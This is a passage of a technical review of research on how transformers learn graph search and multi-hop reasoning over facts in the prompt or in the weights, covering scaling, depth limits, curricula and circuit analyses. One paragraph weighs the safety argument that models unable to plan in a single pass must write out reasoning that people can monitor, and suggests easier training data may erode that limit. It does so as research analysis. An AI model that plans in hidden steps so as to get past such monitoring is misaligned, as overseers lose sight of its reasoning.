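| Saparov and colleagues | Directed graphs without cycles, up to 41 vertices | 6, unmasked | Merging reachable sets | Reconstructed computation graphs |
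| Ye and colleagues | Random undirected graphs, mostly 8 to 64 vertices | 1 to 3, unmasked | Multiplying adjacency matrices, with degree counting as a shortcut | Proofs, learned weights, accuracy by distance |
| Cohen and colleagues | Undirected connected graphs, 3 to 10 vertices | 2, masked | Comparing coordinates of edges | Correlations, attention patterns |
| Dai and colleagues | Parts of one fixed graph | 5, masked | Joining edges and recalling memorised ones | Transcoder traces |

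No two rows share the same graphs, depth and mask, and the evidence ranges from causal tests to correlations. The differences between the algorithms may therefore come from the task, the architecture or the method of analysis. They are still a reason not to treat any one circuit as the way transformers search. A test for path merging in a large language model could miss a search that works by climbing or by comparing distances.

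## Do larger models learn to search larger graphs?

If reach doubles at each layer, a transformer needs only a few extra layers to search a much larger graph. But the model still has to learn to do this in training, and making it larger may or may not help. In separate experiments, Saparov and colleagues increased the graph size with the model size fixed, and the model size with the graph size fixed.

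### Larger graphs, then larger models

In the first experiment, every model had 8 layers and a width of 16 and trained on 236 million examples from the balanced distribution. For each maximum graph size, Saparov and colleagues trained 14 models with different random starting weights. They counted a model as converged if its training accuracy reached 99.5%. As the graphs grew, the share of models that converged fell towards zero. The lowest test loss among the 14 also rose, and did so faster at larger sizes.

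Part of that rise may come from how the loss is computed rather than from worse search. When several paths reach the goal, the loss counts only one randomly chosen path as correct, so even a perfect model has some loss, and this minimum may change with graph size. The falling share of converged seeds is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the test loss.

Too little training is a more plausible cause than too few layers. With doubling, eight layers could cover 128 edges, enough for the longest balanced problem in a graph of more than 250 vertices. The six-layer model described earlier learned to search graphs of up to 41 vertices, but it trained on 883 million examples. It made about as many weight updates as these models, roughly 0.9 million, but each update averaged over 1,024 examples instead of 256. Some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more examples or larger batches.

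The second experiment used graphs with at most 31 vertices and models with widely varying numbers of parameters, with four seeds per size. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a plateau at a loss of about 1. But Saparov and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and how much training it needed to leave the plateau and find the solution.

A loss of 1 means the model gives the right vertex a probability of about 0.37, roughly what it would get by guessing among two or three children of the start vertex. The larger models may therefore have learned faster which vertices are next to the start, without learning any faster how to choose between them.

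Making the models larger also didn't help the versions with causal masking, learned embeddings and rotary position embeddings. But Saparov and colleagues used only two seeds per setting for these versions, so they could have missed a moderate benefit from size.

### Why this is not a scaling law

Saparov and colleagues did not fit a formula to these results, and the smooth curve of a standard scaling law would describe them poorly because each run either found the solution or stayed on the plateau. Graph size mainly affected a run's chance of finding the solution.

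Averaging the loss over seeds would hide this. Suppose a converged model has a loss of 0.1 and a stuck one has a loss of 1. The average over ten seeds is 0.82 if two converge and 0.28 if eight do. The average would fall smoothly as the success rate rose, even though no single model had a loss near either average.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports the same kind of split in models that learn addition and are then tested on longer numbers than they saw in training. At many model sizes, the scores formed a high cluster and a low one. When a researcher trains only one model per size, performance seems to change smoothly if all the models land in the same cluster, but seems to jump suddenly if one lands in the low cluster and the next size up lands in the high one.

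The lowest loss among several seeds has a different problem, which is that it depends on how many seeds the experimenter tries. If each run has a probability p of converging, the chance that at least one of 14 converges is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁴

If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of 14 runs succeeds is 77% for p = 0.1 and 25% for p = 0.02. Even with a success rate of 19%, all 14 runs would fail about one time in twenty. So when no seed converges at some graph size, we can conclude that success is uncommon there, but not that it is impossible. With four seeds per model size, we could detect only a large effect of model size on the success rate.

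The random walks mentioned earlier, which require no search, do produce smooth scaling laws. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov found that, for walks on a graph of 8,192 vertices, the excess loss (the loss above its floor) fell on average as N^−1.03 with the number of parameters N and as D^−0.75 with the amount of data D. Doubling the model's size roughly halved the excess loss, and doubling the data cut it by about 40%. Power laws fitted the results better than exponential curves, with a mean squared error about 7 times smaller for model size and 24 times smaller for data.

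The task amounts to learning a table of each vertex's neighbours, each of which is equally likely to come next. The loss falls as the model learns more of the table, so progress can be gradual, whereas a partly learned search does not lower the loss.

### The depth ceiling

Saparov and colleagues trained models on a mixture of short and long searches. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested whether models can learn a long search without training on shorter ones. They used path-star graphs with k arms of m edges each and asked only for the first vertex on the way to the goal. They trained each model on a single combination of k and m. They left out m = 2 because the answer is then the vertex next to the goal.

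Guessing is right more often when there are fewer arms, so Xu and colleagues converted accuracy into a score they call skill:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Guessing gives a skill of 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two arms and 0.67 with ten. Xu and colleagues credited a model with depth m if it beat guessing for at least one of k = 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10, at a significance level of 10⁻⁵. The test is generous, since a model can pass it while getting many answers wrong.

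The table shows the greatest depth each model reached. The Qwen models are open-weight language models from Alibaba, and the numbers in their names are their parameter counts in billions. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 are proprietary models from OpenAI.

| Model | Training graphs per setting | Greatest depth m | Numbers of arms solved at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
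| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 | all five |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 4 | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | all five |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 2, 3, 5, 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | three examples in the prompt | 7 | at least one |

The small transformer had 8 layers and was trained from scratch. It did not get past a depth of 3 even with 16 or 32 layers, up to 8 attention heads or a width of up to 512, and some of these changes made it worse at that depth. Fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) took the largest models only two steps further.

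Model size helped more with the number of arms than with depth. The small transformer failed with ten arms even at a depth of 3, where Qwen 2.5-7B had perfect skill. The total size of the graph does not explain the failures either, since GPT-4o solved graphs with ten arms of three edges (31 vertices) but not graphs with two arms of six edges (13 vertices).

The training curves resemble the plateau that Saparov and colleagues saw. The small transformer first learned to name any neighbour of the start, which took its accuracy to 1/k. Then it either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or stayed at 1/k while it memorised its training graphs. With ten arms, it didn't complete the first stage. The language models always completed that stage, and when they failed, it was at the jump to near-perfect accuracy.

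OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues tested it only by prompting, with its hidden reasoning switched off. It reached a depth of 5 without examples and a depth of 7 with three examples. With examples, its average skill was 0.82 at a depth of 5 and 0.63 at a depth of 6, and it failed at a depth of 8. Xu and colleagues treat 7 as a lower bound on what fine-tuning would achieve, because fine-tuning did at least as well as prompting on every other model. But this result doesn't show that GPT-5.4 discovered the strategy without practice on easier problems, because its earlier training may have included path problems of many lengths.

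### Discovering a strategy and executing it

Models could carry out searches at greater depths than they could discover them. Xu and colleagues trained each language model on the hardest setting it had solved, then tested it at every depth from 3 to 10. Each was nearly perfect up to its training depth. Qwen 3-32B, trained at depth 5, still beat guessing at depth 8, though its performance fell as depth increased. The paper's summary gives 8 as the overall limit, but in its more detailed account, GPT-4o beat guessing four steps beyond its training depth, which would be depth 9. Yet no model trained directly at a depth of 6 or more did better than guessing.

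Weights that solve some six-step problems therefore exist, and gradient descent can reach them through training on five-step problems. This is strong evidence that the failure at depth 6 comes from training, not the architecture.

The wrong answers also suggest that the models had learned a real search. When Qwen 2.5-7B was tested beyond its training depth, 95% of its errors were vertices on the correct arm but past the first step. A model that traces back from the goal and stops too early would make this mistake. When the small transformer solved graphs with four or five arms, its attention moved from the goal towards the start over successive layers, much as in the tree model of Brinkmann and colleagues. Xu and colleagues did not test this pattern by intervening on it.

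The exact ceiling is less certain. As the table shows, the larger models had much less training data, down to 100 graphs per setting for GPT-4o, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The failures are also irregular: GPT-4o failed at a depth of 5 with four arms but solved it with five and ten, and Qwen 3-8B failed at a depth of 4 with two arms but solved all the others. Luck in individual runs, as in the experiments with many seeds, could easily produce such gaps, whereas a fixed limit on depth would not.

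Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might raise the ceiling. They think data alone is unlikely to remove it, because skill drops from nearly perfect to zero within one step and more data did not overcome the limit in the open-weight models. The sharp drop is weak support, because runs that either find the whole solution or remain stuck would produce it whether the obstacle was permanent or just required more training.

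### When the graph is in the weights

In the search experiments so far, the prompt lists the edges, and every example has a new graph. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov instead trained each model on one fixed graph whose edges never appear in the prompt. The model receives two vertices and answers whether a path leads from the first to the second. For pairs it did not see in training, it must rely on what its weights have stored about other pairs.

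Roy and Saparov tested four-layer models with token embeddings of 32 to 1,024 dimensions, using ten seeds per setting. On a two-dimensional grid of 100 vertices, where every edge points towards a higher row or column, larger models had lower test loss, and accuracy approached 100%. On ten separate chains with 100 vertices in total, larger models had higher test loss and no better accuracy.

Adding vertices helped more than adding parameters. With ten chains and embeddings of 256 entries, accuracy on unseen pairs was about 60% for 50 vertices, about 80% for 100 and close to 100% for 200 or more. With 15 or 20 chains, enlarging the embeddings to 1,024 entries did not help at 100 vertices, but enlarging the graph to 400 vertices raised accuracy sharply. Grids with up to five dimensions showed a similar pattern.

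Larger graphs were harder to learn when the edges were in the prompt, but here the reverse is true. When every prompt contains a new graph, extra vertices only make each problem longer. When the graph is fixed, they also add training data, because a graph of 100 vertices has 9,900 ordered pairs and a graph of 400 has 159,600. Lengthening a chain from 10 vertices to 40 also gives each vertex 39 others in its chain instead of 9, so the model has more evidence of where that vertex belongs.

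Roy and Saparov explain the effect of a graph's shape by whether a few coordinates per vertex can capture which vertices are connected by a path. In a two-dimensional grid, a path leads from u to v exactly when neither of v's coordinates is smaller than u's. They point out that this rule can't work for two separate chains placed on a single line. Two dimensions are enough for any number of chains. If each chain has 10 vertices, for example, the vertex at position i of chain c can have the coordinates (10c + i, i − 10c). Moving forward along a chain then increases both coordinates, while moving to another chain increases one and decreases the other.

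Separate chains therefore meet the paper's definition of a two-dimensional grid graph. Gradient descent may still find the layout harder to learn, but the number of dimensions can't by itself explain why chains are harder than grids. A better explanation is that short chains have too few connected pairs, which also fits the large improvement with longer chains.

### Would other ways of scaling work?

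Saparov and colleagues used tiny models, and they say that much larger ones might learn to search. The Depth Ceiling covers far larger models and shows only modest gains in depth from size. This is limited evidence against that possibility, because Xu and colleagues deliberately left out the easier problems that would normally help. Nobody has yet run the experiment of Saparov and colleagues, with mixed lookaheads and unlimited new graphs, on models of that size.

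Another objection is that Saparov and colleagues scaled their models by making them wider, whereas constructions such as Ma and Sojoudi's search further by adding layers. But graphs of 31 vertices require a lookahead of at most 15 steps, which five layers can cover if the search distance doubles with each layer. Extra layers could still make the solution easier to learn, even if the search doesn't need them. Xu and colleagues' small transformer gained nothing from 16 or 32 layers, but it was trained on a fixed set of 100,000 graphs of a single depth, and this lack of variety may have been the main obstacle.

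Saparov and colleagues also trained all their models with the same optimiser and the same learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. A rate that suits a small model can be poor for a large one, so Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov define the loss in a scaling law as the best over a range of optimiser settings. Without such a sweep, poor tuning of the large models could partly explain why Saparov and colleagues found no pattern across model sizes.

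The order of the training problems matters too. A curriculum starts with easy problems and moves on to harder ones. Xu and colleagues argue that the balanced distribution, though unordered, works as an implicit curriculum because a model can learn short searches first and then extend them. This would explain why six-layer models handle lookaheads of up to 20 after balanced training, while much larger models stop at 5 when they train on a single depth. It also agrees with Frydenlund's finding that easier versions of the path-star task make the full task learnable.

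Xu and colleagues tried a different curriculum on their small transformer. They first trained it to write the path backwards from the goal, then removed the written vertices one at a time until only the answer remained. On graphs with two arms, the model then searched perfectly to a depth of 6 in a single pass, twice its previous limit. On graphs with three or more arms, it still failed at a depth of 4, so the curriculum helped only on the narrowest graphs.

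*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) reaches much larger lookaheads. It compares a curriculum that gradually increases the lookahead with training directly at the target. For every target tested from 96 to 128, the curriculum reached 98% accuracy 1.25 to 2.27 times faster. Direct training also reached 98%, so the curriculum reduced computation but was not essential at these lookaheads. A ceiling of five to eight steps is therefore not a general limit on search in a single pass.

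This weakens one conclusion Xu and colleagues draw about AI safety. They argue that if models can't discover long plans internally, they have to write out complex reasoning, which a human or another program can monitor. That argument is strongest for problems that appear in training only in their hardest form. If ordinary training data also contains easier versions, those versions may provide the curriculum that the experiments removed.

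## How does reasoning over memorised facts scale?

To say who taught the author of a novel, a language model usually has to recall two facts that aren't in the prompt: who wrote the novel, then who taught that person. Researchers call each fact a hop, and they call the process implicit multi-hop reasoning if the model does it in one forward pass.

The graph is then stored in the weights, as it was when Roy and Saparov trained models on fixed grids and chains, but its edges have labels. A knowledge graph consists of triples such as (Washington, is the capital of, United States), in which a relation links a head entity to a tail entity. A model learns some of these triples in training, then has to supply one it has never seen but could work out from the others. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather.

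Only some of these problems involve search. Given A and "grandfather of", the model has to find the relevant chain of facts, and most of what it knows about A may not help. A question such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" names every relation in order, so it tests only whether the model can look up one fact after another.

### A best model size for each graph

*Do Larger Language Models Imply Better Generalization?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies language models trained from scratch on triples alone, each made up of a head, a relation and a tail. The researchers replaced all names with random numbers so that a model could not guess answers from the meanings of words. Each of the 1,000 test questions gave the head and relation of an unseen triple, and the model had to pick the tail from ten options. The researchers also measured the test loss on the correct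 tail.

For real-world data, Wang and colleagues used FB15K-237, a sample of the Freebase knowledge base with 14,505 entities, 237 relations and 310,116 triples. As the models grew, the training loss fell steadily, but the test loss fell and then rose. They attribute the rise to memorisation. A large model can lower its training loss by storing every training triple separately, without learning the rules that connect them.

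To vary the graph, the experiments used synthetic graphs generated from random rules. Each rule derives one relation from a chain of two to four others. New entities are more likely to link to entities that already have many edges, as in real knowledge graphs. The table shows how each change to the graph affected the model size with the lowest test loss.

| Change to the graph | Best model size | Best performance |
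|---|---|---|
| More triples sampled from the same graph (10,000 to 100,000) | Larger | Better |
| More relations (10 to 100) | Larger | Generally better |
| More entities, with triples in proportion (1,000 to 10,000) | Larger | Worse |
| More rules (5 to 50) | Little change | Best with 20 rules |
| A larger share of triples that follow from rules (10% to 90%) | Larger, up to a threshold | Better, up to a threshold |

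The best model size shrank with longer training at first, but stopped changing after about 4,000 steps. Neither more training nor more parameters pushed the loss below a minimum that depended on the data.

### Graph search entropy

Wang and colleagues then looked for a single property of the graph that would predict the best size. They propose the graph search entropy,

H(G) = N_e (log λ + Hʳ)

where N_e is the number of entities and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix A. The number of different n-step walks through the graph grows roughly as λⁿ, so log λ is the greatest average uncertainty per step that a random walk can have about the next entity. Hʳ is the uncertainty about the next relation on the same walk:

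Hʳ = −Σᵢ ρᵢ Σⱼ Sʳᵢⱼ log Sʳᵢⱼ

Here ρᵢ is the fraction of time a long walk spends at entity i, and Sʳᵢⱼ is the probability that the walk leaves i by an edge with relation j. The walk steps from i to k with probability (Aᵢₖ/λ)(ψₖ/ψᵢ), where ψ is the eigenvector for λ. The 2025 paper gives ρᵢ as ψᵢ/‖ψ‖², but these values don't generally sum to 1. For an undirected graph, the standard formula has ψᵢ² in the numerator.

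Suppose every entity has four outgoing edges, each with a different relation and leading to a different entity. Then λ is 4 and the walk takes each edge with probability 1/4, so log λ and Hʳ are both log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Each 1,000 such entities add 1,000 × (2 + 2) = 4,000 bits to H(G). This counts the same choice twice, because choosing one of four edges determines both the relation and the next entity, and carries only 2 bits. H(G) is therefore closer to an index of complexity than to an exact amount of information.

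Across the synthetic graphs, a straight-line fit to H(G) accounts for 85% of the variation in the best model size (R² = 0.85). The slope is about 124 parameters per bit, or 0.008 bits per parameter. The 4,000 extra bits in the example would therefore raise the best size by about 496,000 parameters.

That figure assumes logarithms to base 2. Wang and colleagues express the slope in bits but don't state the base in their formulas. If they used natural logarithms without converting, the increase would be about 344,000. They also don't give the line's intercept in the text, so the slope can be used to predict how much the best size differs between two graphs, but not the best size for either one.

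The line, fitted only to synthetic graphs, also predicted a model size very close to the best one observed for FB15K-237. This is encouraging, but it is only one real graph. Part of the fit may also simply reflect that bigger graphs need bigger models, since H(G) is proportional to the number of entities, which varied tenfold.

### Storing a fact and reasoning with it

Allen-Zhu and Li had estimated that a language model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, roughly 250 times the figure of 0.008. In the talk *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, the paper's first author, Wang (2026), uses the two numbers to compare how many parameters memorising and reasoning need. But the numbers refer to different kinds of entropy. Allen-Zhu and Li's measure covers everything needed to specify the facts, while graph search entropy covers only the uncertainty of walking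 through a fixed graph.

In the example, the graph grows from 10,000 to 11,000 entities, so specifying where one edge leads takes log₂ 11,000, or about 13.4 bits. The 4,000 new edges take about 54,000 bits to specify, although they add only 4,000 bits of graph search entropy. At 2 bits per parameter, storing them would take about 27,000 parameters, compared with 496,000 under the reasoning law. Reasoning would then take about 18 times as many parameters as storage, and the rest of the 250-fold gap would come from the difference in definitions.

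### Do larger models reason worse?

The 2025 paper claimed that too many parameters can impair reasoning. The ICML 2026 version claims only that models above a certain size are not required. It defines the optimal size as the fewest parameters a model needs to come within a small margin ε of the lowest achievable loss. It also judges each model by its lowest loss at any point in training, so later overfitting does not affect the result.

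Under this definition, a model ten times larger than the optimum could reason just as well. Showing that it reasons worse would require the right-hand side of the U to persist under other training conditions, and the evidence for that is weaker. On FB15K-237, accuracy fell only slightly beyond the best size. The loss can rise without much change in accuracy if large models become more confident in their wrong answers. The models also saw each FB15K-237 triple about 30 times and trained without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights that can discourage memorisation.

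The 2026 version adds a proof that the minimum size is proportional to H(G), up to constant factors. The proof assumes that entities share no meaning that a model could use to compress them, and that a model's capacity grows linearly with its number of parameters. It also assumes that the number of parameters needed to represent each entity's possible answers grows linearly with the uncertainty about them, which is already much of the conclusion. The proof constructs a one-layer model that looks up a stored distribution of answers for the entity in the question. The theorem therefore concerns the space needed to store answers, and doesn't show that a model of that size would derive them from rules.

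Wang and colleagues have also become more cautious about applying their results to ordinary language models. In 2025 they wrote that the results were "likely not directly applicable" to pretraining on large text corpora, and they removed "likely" in the 2026 version.

### More hops need more data

In knowledge-graph completion, we don't know how many facts a model combines for each answer. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) controls this number. Its synthetic people have relations such as teacher and instructor, and each relation points to exactly one other person. The training text contains every fact, plus a sample of k-hop questions, which require combining k facts, where k is 2, 3 or 4. The test questions combine the same facts in new ways.

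The experiments used a 12-layer transformer, the smallest GPT-2 design with rotary position embeddings. The number of training questions was gradually increased until accuracy passed 80%. The two datasets had 250 people with 10 relations and 500 people with 20 relations.

| | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions that sufficed, smaller dataset | 4,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
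| All possible questions, smaller dataset | 5,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Training questions that sufficed, larger dataset | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| All possible questions, larger dataset | 40,000 | 800,000 | 16,000,000 |

On the larger dataset, each extra hop multiplied the training data the model needed by ten. Its accuracy on four-hop test questions jumped from 6.3% with 1 million training questions to 100% with 2 million. Yao and colleagues conclude that the data requirement grows exponentially with the number of hops. Their experiments can't establish the exact rate, because they tested three hop counts with a coarse series of training sizes and didn't look for the smallest sufficient number of two-hop questions. The requirement grew more slowly than the number of possible questions, so the share needed for training fell from half at two hops to an eighth at four.

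Restricting the first two relations in every four-hop question to a single choice each let the model learn the task from only 20,000 questions. The model still had to combine four facts, but the number of possible relation sequences fell from 160,000 to 400, the same as for two-hop questions. The amount of training data needed therefore seems to depend more on the number of possible sequences than on the length of the chain.

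Larger models of the GPT-2 design, with up to about 770 million parameters, needed the same amounts of data as smaller ones on the smaller dataset, although Yao and colleagues ran each of these experiments only once.

A curriculum helped much more. When training began with two-hop questions and added longer ones in stages, 100,000 four-hop questions were enough on the larger dataset, instead of 2 million. The curriculum also used 132,000 shorter questions, so the total number of questions fell by a factor of about nine. Mixing the same shorter questions in from the start gave only modest gains. Evidently, an unordered mixture of easy and hard problems is not always enough, though it may have served as a curriculum when the graph was in the prompt.

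### Why each hop may cost a layer

Yao and colleagues also trained models with two to five layers on the smaller dataset. To exceed 90% accuracy, a model needed three layers for two hops, four for three hops and five for four hops. This pattern of one extra layer per hop depends on the accuracy threshold. By the 80% standard used for the data requirement, four layers were enough for both three and four hops.

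Probing and patching a 12-layer model gave more direct evidence. If Jennifer's instructor is Robert, then Robert is the bridge entity in a question about the teacher of Jennifer's instructor, because he links the two facts without being named in the question. Yao and colleagues found that the activations at the final position of a four-hop question contained information about all the bridge entities. They then replaced these activations with those from a question that differed only at one hop. Replacing the first entity had the strongest effect in layer 1, replacing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and replacing later entities mattered in deeper layers.

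When the graph is in the prompt, path merging can double the reach at each layer, because every edge has its own positions and attention can join many stretches of path at once. Facts stored in the weights have no positions to attend to. The model can look up Robert's teacher only after it has computed a vector that represents Robert, so the two lookups must happen in sequence.

Doubling would require the model to treat "teacher of the instructor of" as a single relation. A model could memorise such two-hop facts and answer a four-hop question with two lookups, but it would need far more storage. With 20 relations, 100 people have 2,000 single facts and 40,000 two-hop facts. Patching suggests that the trained model did not do this, because the first and third entities affected its answer, and two-hop lookups would have skipped them.

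Yao and colleagues support linear growth with a theorem. For a transformer with a causal mask,

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

where L is the number of layers, p the bits of precision, d the width and H the number of attention heads. In the question, the relations come before the entity, so the mask keeps their positions from receiving any information about it. Those positions can only pass on a description of the combined relation. For a suitable choice of relations, the number of different combinations grows exponentially with k, while the information that can reach the last few positions grows only in proportion to L·p·d·H.

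The theorem holds only if the attention pattern doesn't depend on the entity, and Yao and colleagues leave open whether they can remove that condition. The bound is also far too weak to explain their experiments. With 16-bit numbers, a width of 768 and 12 heads, it requires more than one layer only when k exceeds about 1.2 million.

### Two-hop circuits and grokking

Two earlier papers had described the same sequence of lookups for two hops, in which shallower layers identify the bridge entity and deeper layers use it to find the answer. *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Boshi Wang et al., 2024) found it in transformers trained on synthetic facts, and *Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) found it in existing language models.

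Language models can fail between the two lookups in this sequence. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) lists *Hopping Too Late* among the studies that trace such failures to bridge entities that don't propagate far enough. If the bridge entity emerges only in a late layer, the layers that could have recalled the second fact may already have run, so the model fails even though it knows both facts.

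Boshi Wang and colleagues found that small transformers learn to reason over memorised facts through grokking, which means that they memorise the training examples first and start to answer new ones correctly only after much more training. Research on grokking suggests that a memorising circuit and a general circuit coexist during training, and that with enough data, weight decay favours the general circuit because that circuit is more efficient. The experiments that produced the U-shaped curve didn't use weight decay. Repeating them with weight decay would show whether large models still do worse.

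The circuit that emerges systematically fails on facts that were never part of a multi-hop training question, even if the model knows each of them separately. The order of the layers plausibly explains this. A model that uses a fact only to answer direct questions can store it in a shallow layer, but a second hop needs that fact in a deeper layer, after the bridge entity is available. Training doesn't push the model to store the fact there unless some training example requires it.

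### Does a fact need practice in pretraining?

Karmim and colleagues tested this limit in text that resembles ordinary prose. They wrote biographies for 100,000 invented people, giving each person attributes such as a birthday and a university, one friend and one enemy. A two-hop question might ask when someone's closest friend was born. Pretraining included all the biographies, but only one group of people appeared in extra texts that combined two facts. The held-out people had friend and enemy links only with one another, so they could not serve as bridge entities in those texts either.

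After pretraining GPT-2 Small in this way, Karmim and colleagues fine-tuned it on questions about 75% of the exposed people. They then tested it on questions about the other 25% and about the held-out group. The table gives accuracy for four of the nine kinds of extra text they tried.

| Extra pretraining text | Two hops, exposed people | Two hops, held-out people | One hop, held-out people |
|---|---|---|---|
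| Sentences that name the bridge entity | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| Sentences that omit it | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| Structured triples that omit it | 71% | 1% | 40% |
| Both kinds, as sentences and triples | 76% | 1% | 82% |

Exposure to two-hop text helped the model answer new questions about people who had appeared in it, but not about anyone else. In some rows the held-out result is hard to interpret, because the model could also no longer recall many of the single facts. With triples that omit the bridge entity, for example, it answered only 40% of one-hop questions about the held-out people. The last row is better evidence that the benefit did not extend to them, since the model recalled 82% of the single facts and still answered almost none of the two-hop questions.

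Text that names the bridge entity did not help on its own, perhaps because the model can copy that entity instead of recalling it. Training on two-hop text did not improve three-hop accuracy, which stayed at 1% to 2% for everyone, including the people in that text.

Without the extra text, models of 124, 354 and 774 million parameters all scored 1% on two-hop questions about held-out people. Karmim and colleagues argue that adding parameters can't make up for a missing training signal. That is plausible, but they tested only small models over a sixfold range of sizes, which isn't enough to show whether the same holds for frontier models. Their data also had only two relations that could serve as a first hop.

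Experiments on larger models suggest that the condition may not require exposure of every fact. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models fine-tuned on invented facts could not combine two of them, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. The circuit account would explain this if the invented fact came first, since the model would need that fact only in shallow layers, and pretraining could already have placed the real one in deeper layers.

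### How many hops can frontier models manage?

Scores on real facts can overstate how well a model reasons. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer correctly without working out the year, because it may have seen her name alongside "United States" many times or may guess a common answer. To reduce this risk, the researchers excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training.

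Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a newer test from facts that language models already know. One two-hop question asks for the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The model must answer immediately, without written steps. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and did better than the later Opus 4.5, so newer models aren't always better at this. The comparison can't isolate the effect of size, because the companies also changed the training data and methods.

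These models do more than the small transformers that Karmim and colleagues trained, but the results don't contradict the exposure account. Ages and atomic numbers appear in many kinds of text, some of which may use them as steps in a longer chain. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that naturally appear together in long documents could replace explicit practice at combining them.

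## Does writing out the steps remove the limit?

Written steps give a transformer more forward passes and a record of where it has been. It can try a branch, reach a dead end and go back, so it doesn't have to find the whole route before writing the first step. With written steps, two layers are in theory enough for a search of any length, as long as the model is wide enough to keep track of the vertices. But trained models still fail on large problems.

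Writing out a search also takes many tokens. Depth-first search crosses an edge at most twice, once going down and once coming back, so searching a graph of n vertices takes at most 2(n − 1) moves. Suppose two branches of 800 edges leave the start and the goal is at the end of one. A model that doubles its reach at each layer needs about ten layers to choose the right branch in one pass. A model that writes out its search needs only two layers, but if it picks the wrong branch first, it has to write 2,400 moves: 800 down the wrong branch, 800 back and 800 down the right one.

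### Depth-first search in two layers

In Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer model, as in their deeper ones, the first layer gathers both ends of each edge at the position of its second vertex. It does the same for the trace (the list of moves the model has written so far), so each position in the trace holds a whole move, such as "from S to X".

The second layer has two heads. The forward head finds the edges that leave the current vertex and raises the scores of the vertices they lead to. It also lowers the score of every vertex already in the trace, so only unvisited children keep a positive score. The backtracking head reads the moves into and out of the current vertex. A move down to a child and the move back from it cancel out, which leaves only the parent, the vertex from which the search first arrived. The parent gets a lower score than an unvisited child, so the model backtracks only when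 the current vertex has no unvisited children.

The table shows the search for G in a graph with the edges S → X, X → Y, S → A and A → G. For illustration, an unvisited child scores 2 and the parent scores 1.

| Trace so far | Forward head | Backtracking head | Next vertex |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | X: 2, A: 2 | – | X (tied with A) |
| S, X | Y: 2 | S: 1 | Y |
| S, X, Y | – | X: 1 | X |
| S, X, Y, X | – | S: 1 | S |
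| S, X, Y, X, S | A: 2 | – | A |
| S, X, Y, X, S, A | G: 2 | S: 1 | G |

The goal does not influence these choices. The model stops when it reaches G. Choosing A over X at the start would require looking ahead, which Ma and Sojoudi's deeper models do before each move.

One layer can also do this job, but only if it is much larger. Ma and Sojoudi measure a layer by its representation size, which is the number of heads times the width times the bits of precision. This is how many bits the layer's attention can deliver to a single position. On dense graphs, where the number of edges grows as N² for N vertices, one layer needs a representation size of order N², while two layers need only about N log N. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 against about 660 for N = 100, a factor of 15. For N = 1,000, the factor is 100.

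The reason is that before the first layer runs, an edge's two vertices are in separate positions. A single layer can find where X begins an edge, but the vector there doesn't contain the edge's second vertex. In the graphs in Ma and Sojoudi's proof, the current vertex is always the same, and only the edge that begins with it varies. The positions that hold the edges' second vertices therefore send the same total to the output position no matter which edge the model needs. That total has to contain the answer for every edge, which takes at least on the order of one bit per edge.

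Only the representation is smaller. Both models have weight matrices with about N² entries, and a dense graph needs about N² tokens just to list its edges.

### When training provably finds the procedure

Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training can find the second layer's attention weights. They use gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, under these conditions:

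- The first layer is already in place, and so are the second layer's value and output weights. Training adjusts only where the two heads attend.
- All training graphs have the same shape, a chain of three edges that leads to a vertex with several children. No edge leads to the goal, so the search has to try every child and go back.
- Every way of numbering the vertices appears equally often.
- The starting weights are small and slightly favour matching a vertex with itself. If they all start equal, the backtracking head may never become active.

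With enough training, the error tends to zero on every directed graph with N vertices, even though the training graphs all have the same simple shape. Ma and Sojoudi checked this for N = 16 on about 64,000 steps from searches of 300 random graphs. Vertices with an edge back to their own parent took about 500 times as long to learn as the rest, because both heads then raise the parent's score.

A proof for trees needs fewer preset weights. In *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, a one-layer model starts with all its trainable attention weights at zero and learns from perfect binary trees. This doesn't conflict with the lower bound for one layer, because the input already combines both ends of each edge in a single vector, which Ma and Sojoudi's model needs its first layer to do.

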